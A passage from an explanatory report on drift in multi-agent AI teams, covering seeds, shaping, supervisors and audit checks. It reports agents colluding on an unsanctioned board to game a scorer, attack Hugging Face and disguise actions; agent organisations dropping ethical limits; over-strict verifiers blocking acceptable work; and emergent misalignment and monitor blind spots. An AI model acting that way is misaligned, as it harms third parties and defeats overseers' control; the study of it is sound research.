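| Potential that encourages matching | To take the risk and match, 100 per cent of the time |
| Potential that encourages mismatching | To take the safe route |
| Fixed bonuses, with the largest for mismatching | To mismatch |

The potential that encouraged matching was 5 at the start, 10 at the risky choice, 15 after a match and 0 elsewhere. Two agents that match gain 5 twice, then lose 15 at the end if we count the potential after the last step as 0. Two agents that play safe lose 5 at once. The shaping adds −5 in total to both routes, so it doesn't favour either, yet it raised the share of matching from 72 to 100 per cent.

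Checking that the shaping had the right mathematical form is not enough to rule it out as the cause of a divergence. In the third row, the potential left all the equilibria in place but encouraged early mismatches, which probably taught the first agent that the risky route was bad.

Designers can also use reward shaping to produce roles on purpose. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* describes shaping schemes for simulated footballers, including one that encourages players to take on specific roles. Such specialisation comes from the design, even though in theory the shaping doesn't change the set of equilibria.

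### Shaping that changes the optimum

The bonuses in the last row were 10 for reaching the risky choice and 30 for a mismatch, and they were not subtracted later. A mismatch was therefore worth −10 + 10 + 30 = 30 in training, compared with 20 for a match and 9 for the safe route. These totals leave out a bonus of 5 for the starting state, which applied to every route. The agents learned to produce mismatches, the worst outcome under the original reward, because the bonuses had made them the best outcome in training.

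Fixed bonuses can also reward an agent for going round in circles, because it can collect the same bonus on every lap. Devlin and Kudenko mention that this kind of problem occurred in earlier work on learning to ride a bicycle. With a potential and no discounting, a lap adds no extra reward, because the agent returns to a state with the same potential.

The designer can score the trained policies on the original reward to find out which kind of effect the shaping had. If the team has found a different equilibrium, no agent should be able to improve that score by changing only its own policy. The mismatching pair fails this test because the first agent could earn 9 by playing safe. However, a shaped team may fail because it has not finished learning, so the designer should also check that its behaviour has settled.

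### Two reward settings and five seeds

The following example uses invented numbers. An agent divides its effort between its own subgoal and helping its teammates. The designer trains the team under two reward settings, A and B, with five seeds each, and records the share of effort the agent gives its own subgoal.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Case one | 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 |
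| Case two | 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55 |

In case one, the setting explains the difference. The share averages 0.20 under one setting and 0.40 under the other, and changing the seed moves it by at most 0.04 within a setting. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five put the five lowest together, so if the setting had no effect, a separation this clean would have a probability of 2/252, or about 0.008.

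In case two, results under both settings range from 0.05 to 0.55 and average 0.30, so the setting does not explain why one agent gives 0.05 and another 0.55. If the designer had trained only once under each setting, the results might have been 0.05 for A and 0.55 for B, which would look like a large effect. But five seeds can't rule out an effect of the setting, because a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in averages runs from about −0.28 to +0.28.

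By the same counting argument, a few runs can establish little. With three seeds per setting, the probability of a perfect separation by chance is 0.10, and with two seeds it is 0.33. Cao and colleagues trained three seeds with their anchor and three without, so their case has to rest partly on the size of the effect and on a plausible mechanism, in which the Decomposer gets more reward by leaking answers.

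We also can't tell whether case one is drift just by attributing the divergence to the setting. If the shared goal requires the agent to spend 40 per cent of its effort on its own subgoal, setting B has corrected a fault in setting A.

### When the training reward fits more than one aim

Seeds can matter so much because of underspecification, which means that models can perform equally well on tests while using different internal mechanisms. Cao and colleagues credit this idea to D'Amour and colleagues (2022). Goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco and colleagues also studied, can result when the training reward fits more than one goal.

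An example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows why perfect training data may not prevent divergence. If every label in the data is correct, an agent can do equally well in training by learning to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. The two policies give different labels only on cases that would fool the engineer.

Even simple agents that differ only in their training seed can have similar training scores but perform very differently later. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares such agents. One succeeded 36 per cent of the time in training and 64 per cent in the later evaluation. Another succeeded 37 per cent of the time in training but only 39 per cent in the evaluation. Across all seeds, evaluation success ranged from about 26 to 67 per cent. These figures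 measure the agents' ability rather than their aims.

The training data determine how much the random seed can affect which goal an agent learns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained on mixtures of ambiguous levels, where the intended goal and a simpler proxy goal led to the same behaviour, and distinguishing levels, where they did not. Agents scored well on the ambiguous levels under nearly every mixture. On the distinguishing levels, agents that scored poorly on the intended goal tended to score well on the proxy, although nobody had trained them on it. A designer can therefore test whether the training data caused an agent to learn the wrong goal by adding distinguishing levels and retraining.

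The order of training can also cause agents to diverge. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, often with one target first and another afterwards. They then let each agent choose between pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. Agents still favoured features of their first target after the second stage of training. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change the agent's preferences. Two agents trained on the same data in a different order may therefore develop different preferences.

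Brown and Young's main analysis covers 108 agents, each trained in a different sequence. With only one agent per sequence, a difference between any two agents could come from the random seed rather than the order. The evidence that training order has an effect comes from patterns that recur across many sequences.

### How much teams vary between seeds

In the game of risky and safe routes, the agents can match on either of two letters. Two teams from different training runs may both earn 10 but fail if they swap a member, because each team learned to match on a different letter. Researchers test for such conventions with cross-play, in which agents from separate runs work together. In self-play, by contrast, agents work with the partners they trained with.

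Cross-play results depend on the task and the training method. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five seeds did about as well with agents from other seeds as with agents from their own. This is evidence against seed-specific conventions, at least in this task.

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) examines whether technical design choices add to the variation between seeds. The researchers trained eight seeds of each of 22 versions of Other-Play, a training method meant to stop agents from adopting arbitrary conventions. The versions differed in details such as network type, number of layers and how the learning rate changed. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from another seed of the same version (interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 with partners from a different version (4.75 to 4.94). The design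 details seem to have added nothing to the effect of changing the seed.

But this comparison covers only 11 of the 22 versions. Wolski and colleagues left out the others because their agents scored too low even with their own partners. Feedforward networks did much worse than networks with memory. The design therefore strongly affected whether agents learned the game, but had no visible effect on how well the competent ones worked with strangers. Wolski and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that two training settings can change cross-play scores when agents learn without Other-Play.

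A design change can clearly affect results more than the choice of seed does. In the competitive game described in *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), agents trained with a varied mix of opponents won between 55.7 and 93.9 per cent of games against a random opponent across ten seeds, compared with 21.6 per cent for the earlier design. Even the worst of the ten seeds beat the earlier design by 34 percentage points, so the change almost certainly helped. However, the statistical test treats 21.6 per cent as an exact value. If the earlier design's results varied between seeds as much as the new one's, 21.6 per cent could be unusually low for that design, and the true improvement could be smaller.

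Many studies also report the best run, which hides variation between seeds. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents to cook soup in small simulated kitchens. They predicted specialisation from the layout by estimating how much faster the work would go if both agents did the whole job side by side. Narrow passages and a single pot reduce this speed-up, so they should favour specialists. In kitchens of equal size, a classifier based on this estimate correctly sorted about 91 per cent of test cases into specialists and generalists.

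This is good evidence that the layout influences roles. But the researchers trained ten seeds for each case and analysed the one with the highest reward, or the average of those that tied. We therefore know what the most successful team did, but not how often another seed would have produced a different division of labour.

The same experiments show that agents can specialise for a systematic reason, rather than because of an unlucky seed, even when no designer asked them to. As the number of possible situations grew, agents specialised more, even where generalists would in theory have been more efficient. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that specialising is easier to learn when exploration is difficult.

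### How much fine-tuned language models vary between seeds

The random seed usually matters less when fine-tuning an existing language model, because the runs usually start from the same trained weights, but it can still change the result. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 in accuracy on one language test across five seeds, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. However, accuracy measures ability, and a model can become less accurate without its objective changing.

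Studies of emergent misalignment come closer to measuring aims. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. The difference between the two results isolates the effect of the insecure data from that of fine-tuning in general. The table shows how much worse the insecure version scored than the secure one on a ten-point alignment scale. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

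| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models did not show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein count only the first two as consistently misaligned, and describe the other three as inconsistent because their results were significant with only one seed. But all five models did worse on insecure code with both seeds, so the lack of significance with one seed doesn't mean the effect was absent. A gap between 0.99 and 2.06 may itself be due to chance. The safer reading is that the data made these models worse and the seed affected how much worse.

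The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 of training with one seed, and up to step 12 with the other. Comparing the two runs at step 20 could therefore wrongly suggest that the first seed prevents misalignment rather than delaying it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give a reason not to expect too much from retraining. They tried different learning schedules, but no run that learned the narrow task equally well stayed better aligned. The models' internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning could also predict how well aligned their answers to particular questions would be afterwards. In such a case, the choice of starting model may matter more than the path training takes from there.

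### When the design leaves the choice to chance

Design and chance sometimes cause divergence together. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), identical agents competed under four kinds of market conditions. Each agent began with an equal weight of 0.25 on every condition. One agent happened to win a few early rounds in rising markets. The rules turned this small lead into a lasting role, because winning increased the agent's expertise in rising markets and helped it win there again. Its weight on rising markets grew to 0.42 after 50 rounds and 0.82 after 500, while the other agents specialised in other conditions.

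*EVOCHAMBER* (2026) separates the effects of design and chance in a pool of agents that adapts as it works through a stream of problems. An index of specialisation was nearly the same in three runs (0.131, 0.114 and 0.123), but a different agent became the leading specialist in hard mathematics each time. The design led to a specialist in every run, but chance determined which agent it was. The runs differed in the order of their problems, which we would call a design choice rather than chance if an engineer had set it deliberately.

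A designer can therefore vary the seed and the design together, and compare the results.

| Results across seeds under the current design | After changing one feature of the design | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All similar | The result changes for all seeds | That feature caused the result |
| Different | The seeds now agree | Chance chose the result, but that feature allowed it |
| Different | The seeds still differ as much | Chance chose the result, and something else allows it |

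Comparing only averages would miss the case in the second row. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that across seeds an agent gives its own subgoal between 0.28 and 0.32 of its effort under setting A, and between 0.05 and 0.55 under setting B. Both settings average 0.30, but the choice of setting determines how much the seed affects the result.

The remedy also depends on the cause. If the reviewer learns to check the work under some random seeds and to trust the solver under others, the designer could train several teams and keep a good one. This works only if a test can identify the good team, and the training score can't when all the teams score alike. Training with several different solvers would be more reliable, because a reviewer that trusts one of them without checking would then lose reward.

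### Noise between runs of the same team

A team can also behave differently from run to run after training has ended. Yang and colleagues ran two conditions that were identical up to the first verdict, but that verdict differed on 6.4 per cent of problems. They had set the temperature to zero, which should minimise randomness in how a model picks each word, but the models ran on a shared server, where the output still varied.

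These repeats show how much results vary when the design stays the same, which gives a baseline for judging the effects of design. Between the identical conditions, the share of opening rounds in which all three agents gave their own answer differed by at most 0.04. Removing the role prompts changed that share by more than 0.7, so noise can't explain the change.

Measures based on few cases vary more. When Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment with roles on 400 problems, final accuracy fell only from 0.825 to 0.818, but the share of initially failed problems that the team later solved rose from 0.146 to 0.198. The published rates are consistent with 12 recoveries out of 82 failures in the original and 18 out of 91 in the repeat. Six more recoveries thus produced an apparent improvement of more than a third, with no change in the design.

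Repeating runs of one trained team can't replace training more teams. If a designer trains k teams and runs each one n times, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_seed / k + σ²_run / (kn)

where σ_seed is the standard deviation between trained teams and σ_run is the standard deviation between runs of one team. Suppose these are 0.10 and 0.20. One hundred runs of a single team give a standard error of 0.102, while 20 runs of each of five teams give 0.049. The number of runs is the same, but only the second design samples the differences that training creates.

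## Can agents keep their roles while the team loses its goal?

A reviewer agent may follow its role exactly while the team fails. One way this happens is subgoal dominance, where an agent puts its own part of the task above the team's goal. The team can also fail when every agent acts reasonably but their combined work is something the designer would reject. A monitor that only compares agents with their role contracts can miss both kinds of failure.

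### When an agent's own subgoal takes over

A team turns its goal into subgoals, such as finding a fact or checking an answer. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) say that goal drift occurs when a temporary subgoal dominates the overall goal. In one of their examples, a search agent must identify an actress to answer a question. Its first search identifies her, but it then runs three more searches on the same film. In another, a verifier keeps rejecting answers that already meet the task's requirements, much as the strict Reviewer did in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Each action can look sensible by itself because it fits the agent's role.

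Suppose the solver in the mathematics team gets 80 of 100 problems right, and the user sees only the answers that the reviewer approves.

| Reviewer | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 78 | 8 | 91% |
| Strict | 40 | 0 | 100% |

The strict reviewer never approves a mistake, but its team delivers about half as many correct answers. If each correct answer scores 1 point and each wrong one loses c points, the lenient reviewer's team scores 78 − 8c and the strict reviewer's team scores 40. Strictness is therefore better only if a wrong answer does more than 4.75 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A contract to approve only correct answers doesn't specify how much harm a wrong answer does, so we can't tell from the contract alone whether the strict reviewer serves the shared goal.

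### Can a supervisor bring the team back?

Shen, Gong and colleagues trained a separate supervisor model to monitor a team and intervene when the team goes off course. In their multi-agent test, five agents with different roles worked in a fixed order to search for answers. The supervisor received the goal and each message passed from one agent to the next, and it could attach a note to the message or send it back.

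To train the supervisor, the researchers returned to intermediate points in earlier runs. At each point s, they tried G different interventions, let the run continue several times after each one, and averaged the rewards. They then compared each average R̄ⱼ with b, the average reward without an intervention, to give the point a priority:

q(s) = (1/G) Σⱼ |R̄ⱼ − b|

The supervisor learned to recognise high-priority points and to choose interventions that raised the reward. The table gives averages over seven sets of questions. F1 here measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

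| Supervisor | When it intervenes | F1 | Agent turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 42.49 | 9.2 |
| Untrained | On about a quarter of turns | 41.44 | 13.5 |
| Trained | On about a quarter of turns | 46.39 | 10.4 |
| Untrained | At every handover | 35.34 | 24.1 |
| Trained | At every handover | 47.83 | 11.9 |

Requiring an untrained supervisor to intervene at every handover lowered the team's performance by 7 points and more than doubled the length of its runs. A supervisor is also an agent with a subgoal, and it can do the same damage as an over-strict verifier if it keeps sending back acceptable work.

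The trained supervisor clearly helped, but the scores don't show how much drift it corrected. The formula uses absolute values, so a point gets high priority whenever interventions make a large difference, for better or worse. An agent that is on course but easily confused by a bad instruction would also get high priority.

These results are consistent with subgoal dominance but don't prove it. The score on one set of multi-step questions rose from 38.8 to 56.9 with the trained supervisor at every handover, while scores on two of the three sets of single-step questions fell by about 3 points. Multi-step questions give agents more subgoals to get stuck on, which could explain the gain, but a helpful supervisor also has more chances to suggest the next step on these questions.

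The supervisor's own ability can't explain the whole gain, at least for single agents. Shen, Gong and colleagues also trained the same model to plan the work beforehand or check it afterwards. A single agent's average score rose from 42.7 to about 46 with planning and about 45 with checking, compared with 49.4 when the model intervened during the work.

### Agents that never take up their roles

An agent can also fail its team by giving its role too little weight. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents often follow a proxy utility, a general standard of good behaviour left over from training, instead of the standard their role calls for.

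In their model, an agent doesn't know its role θ for certain and has to infer it from evidence Y, which includes its prompt and the messages it has seen. It gives each possible role a probability and then chooses the action a with the highest expected utility in the current state s:

a ∈ arg max E[U(s, a; θ) | Y]

If the evidence contains little information about the role, the probabilities stay close to the general ones from training. Ye and colleagues use the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where the agent makes an error because these general probabilities favour it, and a different action would have prevented the run from failing.

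One of their theorems is that two agents with similar starting beliefs that interpret evidence in similar ways choose different actions with probability at most δ, which is small if the similarities are close. If their roles require different actions, at least one agent therefore acts wrongly with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, that would be at least 90 per cent of the time.

However, this bound also requires that agents rarely face two actions that are almost equally good. In those cases, a tiny difference in belief is enough to make two agents choose differently, so similar beliefs don't guarantee similar actions.

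Ye and colleagues propose better evidence as the remedy. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to read the record of a run, name the agent and step at fault, and suggest a correction. They compared the model's help with other kinds of help for teams of GPT-4o agents on four tests of coding, data analysis, chemistry and mathematics.

| Help given to the team | Average gain in accuracy, percentage points |
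|---|---|
| Another attempt, with no new information | 0.2 |
| General feedback | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o's own reflections | 0.5 |
| Corrections from the trained model | 7.1 |

The last figure is based on a data analysis score of 35.0, but the paper's main table gives 31.2 for the same condition, which would reduce the average gain to about 6.1 points. With either score, specific corrections helped much more than another attempt.

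This is weaker evidence that proxy utilities caused the errors. Ye and colleagues suggest that if a correction repairs a failed run, the agent lacked evidence rather than ability. But a correction can also supply knowledge or skill that the agent didn't have.

The cause matters because a repair for one problem can worsen another. A more forceful role prompt might help a verifier that ignores its role, but it could make an over-strict verifier stricter.

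### When every agent does its job

*Homo Agenticus* (Krishnan, 2026) describes AI agents as "role-absorbed", meaning that they can do an assigned job well while ignoring the institution around it. Krishnan argues that aligned agents can still build misaligned organisations because each improves its own part of the work without considering the whole. The essay presents this as a general observation from experiments with agents.

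In the mathematics team, the planner might shorten its plans to save time, the solver might skip any step the plan leaves out, and the reviewer might check only the final answer. If no contract requires answers that a person can follow, the team has lost that part of its goal without any agent breaking its contract.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether something similar happens to ethical constraints. They are a different group from the one that trained the supervisor, and most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They define an AI organisation as a group of language models that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal, and they compared such groups with the same model working alone.

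Ten of the twelve tasks involved a consultancy. The researchers based each one on a case where a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one task, a regional bank wanted higher profits from consumer lending, and the most profitable loans carried higher rates for people with poor credit. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails about the request, and a communications director wrote the final proposal.

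The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coders who approved one another's code. The first was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, using data in which misinformation tended to be more popular. The second was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

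Each task had a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. For the consultancy, a language model graded the proposals, using Anthropic's published constitution for Claude as its standard of ethics. For the software, the researchers ran the code and measured either views and misinformation or costs and missed cases of sepsis, depending on the task. The table shows the organisation's average score minus the single agent's for two versions of Claude.

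| Setting | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, organisations were more effective and less ethical than single agents in all three settings. Shen, Zhu and colleagues report in a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog that, in the bank setting, the single agent called the most profitable approach predatory and proposed programmes to improve customers' financial health. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The organisation proposed identifying customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

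### How the ethical constraint disappeared

According to Shen, Zhu and colleagues, dividing the work narrowed what each agent considered. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those responsible for web searches or financial projections just did their jobs. A single agent working on the whole problem always considered the ethics explicitly.

Some agents raised concerns, but other agents often ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the objections were less likely to reach the final proposal. In one run of the news task, a coder proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. A second coder, whose own algorithm was more balanced, approved it.

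Checking each agent against its role might have found little wrong, because the search agent searched and the financial agent made its projections. A record of which agents stopped writing to which others would have been more useful, since it could have shown the team cutting off the members that objected.

It is less clear whether this counts as objective drift. Drift requires a change over time, and the study compares two ways of organising the work rather than following one team over time. If following the constitution is part of the shared goal, the organisation's poor ethics score looks more like a design error than drift.

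### An attack that agents organised themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

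Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible. On the board, they soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents were trying to get a passing score, even though OpenAI was running the evaluation to find out what they could do.

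The agents divided the work extensively. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from this coordinator, either directly or through others. The agents also developed rules for claiming jobs, putting work on hold and vetoing actions, although they sometimes came into conflict.

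Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the group useful information. Others acted as recruiters and pressed agents that were low on budget to volunteer too. This is the reverse of subgoal dominance, because these agents sacrificed their assigned tasks to a collective aim. They might have scored highly on a test that checked only for complementary roles, even though they shared an aim that OpenAI did not want.

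Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. About 500 of all the agents on the board stayed out, but we can't count them all as refusals. At most 53 of them were among the 533, so most came from outside that group, and many may have finished before the attack or arrived too late.

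Under the scope it had agreed with OpenAI, METR did not investigate how training produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. METR also couldn't run new tests on the main model, and it relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse the records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, though the cases METR found were all small-scale. The exact figures are therefore less certain than the overall account.

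### Do these results reflect the scenario more than drift?

A sceptic could argue that the researchers created the conflict in the AI organisations study. They chose tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics, and no solution to the software tasks could fully satisfy both. On this view, the agents did what their prompts encouraged, and the results are weak evidence of how ordinary teams behave.

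Shen, Zhu and colleagues also gave the same tasks to the same model working alone, so the conflict in the tasks can't by itself explain the difference. They gave the single agent a list of the consultancy's roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them, which makes role-play a less likely explanation.

With Opus 4.1, more frequent refusals appear to explain only part of single agents' advantage on ethics. The total advantage was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and 2.27 points, or about 78 per cent of it, remained when refusals were left out.

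The grader might also have favoured cautious wording. To check this, the researchers had crowdworkers rate 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave the organisations an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, while the language-model grader gave them 0.42 and 0.85. The crowdworkers also saw a large gap, though a smaller one. Their ratings show that the grader agrees with ordinary ethical judgment, but don't show whether it agrees with experts.

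The gap doesn't seem to depend on one unusual organisation either. In a sample of 90 organisations that varied in size, roles and lines of communication, these differences had little effect. The share of agents prompted to ignore ethics mattered more. Adding simple forms of review did not close the gap.

But these checks don't separate the effect of having several agents from the effect of their prompts, because the prompts create the roles. A narrow instruction to make financial projections may be enough to remove ethics from an agent's reasoning, even without teammates. Giving that instruction to an agent working alone would help show whether the prompt or the team matters more.

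The choice of model matters. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, it made both the single agent and the organisation more careful by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini's organisations often got basic coordination wrong, such as sending emails in the right format. Shen, Zhu and colleagues claim only that this failure occurs in some realistic settings, and their evidence supports that. It doesn't show how common the failure is, because they chose the tasks for the conflicts in them.

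The July incident is harder to dismiss as artificial, because nobody designed the evaluation to provoke an attack and the target was a real company. But the impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, and their mistaken belief about the scorer gave them a reason to investigate it. Repeating the evaluation in a secure environment, with solvable tasks and the same opportunity to communicate, would show how much the impossible tasks contributed.

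## What should an audit establish before calling a difference drift?

Auditors have no standard test for whether a change in an agent is drift. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found no accepted criterion for goal drift, which here means objective drift. They describe distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation as an open challenge.

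One of their examples is a system that reorders military priorities as a situation changes. It may have received new intelligence, in which case it is doing its job, or it may have misread the commander's intent. Either can produce the same new list, so an auditor who sees only the list can't tell which happened.

Richard and colleagues want testers to be able to separate a change in behaviour from noise, find its cause, judge whether it was warranted, and correct it if necessary. They discuss execution logs, replays of recorded runs, and experiments that alter an agent's memory as ways to find the cause. These methods help explain a change, but someone still has to judge whether it was warranted. The review covers public documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, so classified programmes may have gone further.

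Researchers have proposed numerical measures of drift, but the cut-offs are specific to individual experiments. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a score that compares an agent's plans and actions with its original specification. Menon and colleagues counted a model as having switched goals if its average drift from the old goal exceeded 0.8 over the last ten steps. That cut-off suits their stock-trading simulation, but an auditor can't use it to decide how many answers a reviewer agent can write before it no longer counts as a reviewer.

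### What current guidance asks for

Guidance for organisations that use agents covers records and permissions more than drift. One of the more detailed documents is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in May 2026. It lists practices that organisations "should consider" but are not required to adopt. Several would give an auditor useful evidence.

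| Recommendation | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Give each agent its own identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent | Which agent acted, and who answers for it |
| Record the authority that people delegate to agents | What the agent had permission to do |
| Log each step and the messages between agents, and keep records of failures from being deleted | How the work was actually divided |
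| Test agents separately and together, and repeat the tests | How much behaviour varies when nothing has changed |
| Define what triggers a review, such as a new model, new tools or unusual behaviour | What changed before the behaviour did |

One of the framework's case studies comes close to a machine-enforced role contract. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that states which employee records the agent can use and the most it can transfer. The system blocks and logs anything outside those limits. An auditor can therefore compare the agent's actions with a credential issued before the run.

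IMDA also suggests matching the depth of a review to the risk, with a lighter process for minor changes such as refining a prompt and possibly a full review for a new model. This advice could mislead an organisation that runs a team of language models, because the prompt often contains the role contract. For example, deleting the sentence that forbids a planner from giving answers is a small edit, but it removes the boundary between two roles.

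In the same month, cybersecurity agencies from five countries jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith says the guidance focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also advise operators to keep a registry of trusted agents, bind each identity to authorised roles, and refuse access to any unregistered agent.

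These access controls cover only part of a role. They could stop a reviewer from making a payment, but probably not from writing an answer, because a reviewer with permission to send comments can put an answer in one.

A change elsewhere in the team can also make earlier evidence out of date. Richard and colleagues discuss a rule that reopens the safety assessment whenever someone changes the team's members or structure. They cite Reid and colleagues (2025), who argue that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Under the rule, replacing the solver would trigger a new audit of the reviewer, even if nobody had changed the reviewer.

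### An order of checks

The following order of checks combines this guidance with the experimental research, but it is not an established standard. It starts with documents and logs, which are easy to examine, and leaves retraining until last.

| Check | Answer | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone write the role down before the change? | Yes, and the agent now departs from it | Role drift, if the change is larger than noise |
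| | No | Role drift undetermined |
| Is the change larger than the noise between repeat runs? | Yes | The behaviour has changed |
| | No | No change shown, or undetermined if there were few runs |
| Does it alter the shared goal or only the division of work? | It breaks a recorded requirement of the goal | Objective drift |
| | It changes only who does what | Specialisation if it is stable, and also role drift if it breaks the contract |
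| | The recorded goal doesn't settle the matter | Objective drift undetermined |
| What happens to the score when the agent is held to its role? | It falls | The departure helps the specified objective |
| | It stays the same | The departure has no measurable effect on the score |
| | It rises | The departure harms the specified objective |
| Does the change recur across seeds and vanish when the designer reverses one choice? | Yes | That choice favours the change |
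| | It appears in some seeds, with or without that choice | Chance plays a part, and the choice doesn't explain it |
| | Nobody can retrain the team | Cause undetermined |

A written role is useful only if the auditor knows when it took effect and who approved it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines task drift as a shift in an agent's governing objective without authorisation from an authenticated source. If an authorised person told the reviewer to start writing answers, the new behaviour isn't drift, even if it is a bad idea. The auditor should therefore look for such an instruction before running experiments.

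Richard and colleagues suggest measuring noise by running the same task repeatedly with the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory fixed. Each measure needs its own noise estimate, because a team's accuracy may be steady while its division of labour varies. This check could rule out many claims. The review cites a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

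The reference period should also stay fixed. Suppose a reviewer writes its own answer in 5 per cent of cases, and the share rises by one point each week. A monitor that compares each week with the week four weeks earlier measures a difference of only 4 points, so an alarm set at 10 points never sounds, even though the share reaches 40 per cent after 35 weeks. Richard and colleagues warn that a baseline that updates itself can absorb slow degradation in this way, and advise pairing it with a fixed one.

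If a language model labels the agents' messages, the auditor has to test the labels too. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that such labels can change when someone rewords the scoring instructions without changing their meaning. In another study they cite, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised false positives by up to 90 per cent. It is safer to score what the agent did and check a sample of the labels by hand.

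The goal is harder to check than the role. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition* gives the example of an agent that is fixing a login bug. If the agent also updates a related security library, the paper counts this as refining the task. If it starts optimising unrelated database queries instead, it has drifted. The distinction is easy to apply here because "fix the login bug" is a clear objective. It would be much harder to apply if the objective were "produce good answers", because people could disagree about what that includes.

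The logs may not contain enough information to settle whether a difference is drift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that if two runs leave identical records but only one has drifted, no monitor that reads only the record can classify both correctly, because the same input must produce the same result. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they read the same record.

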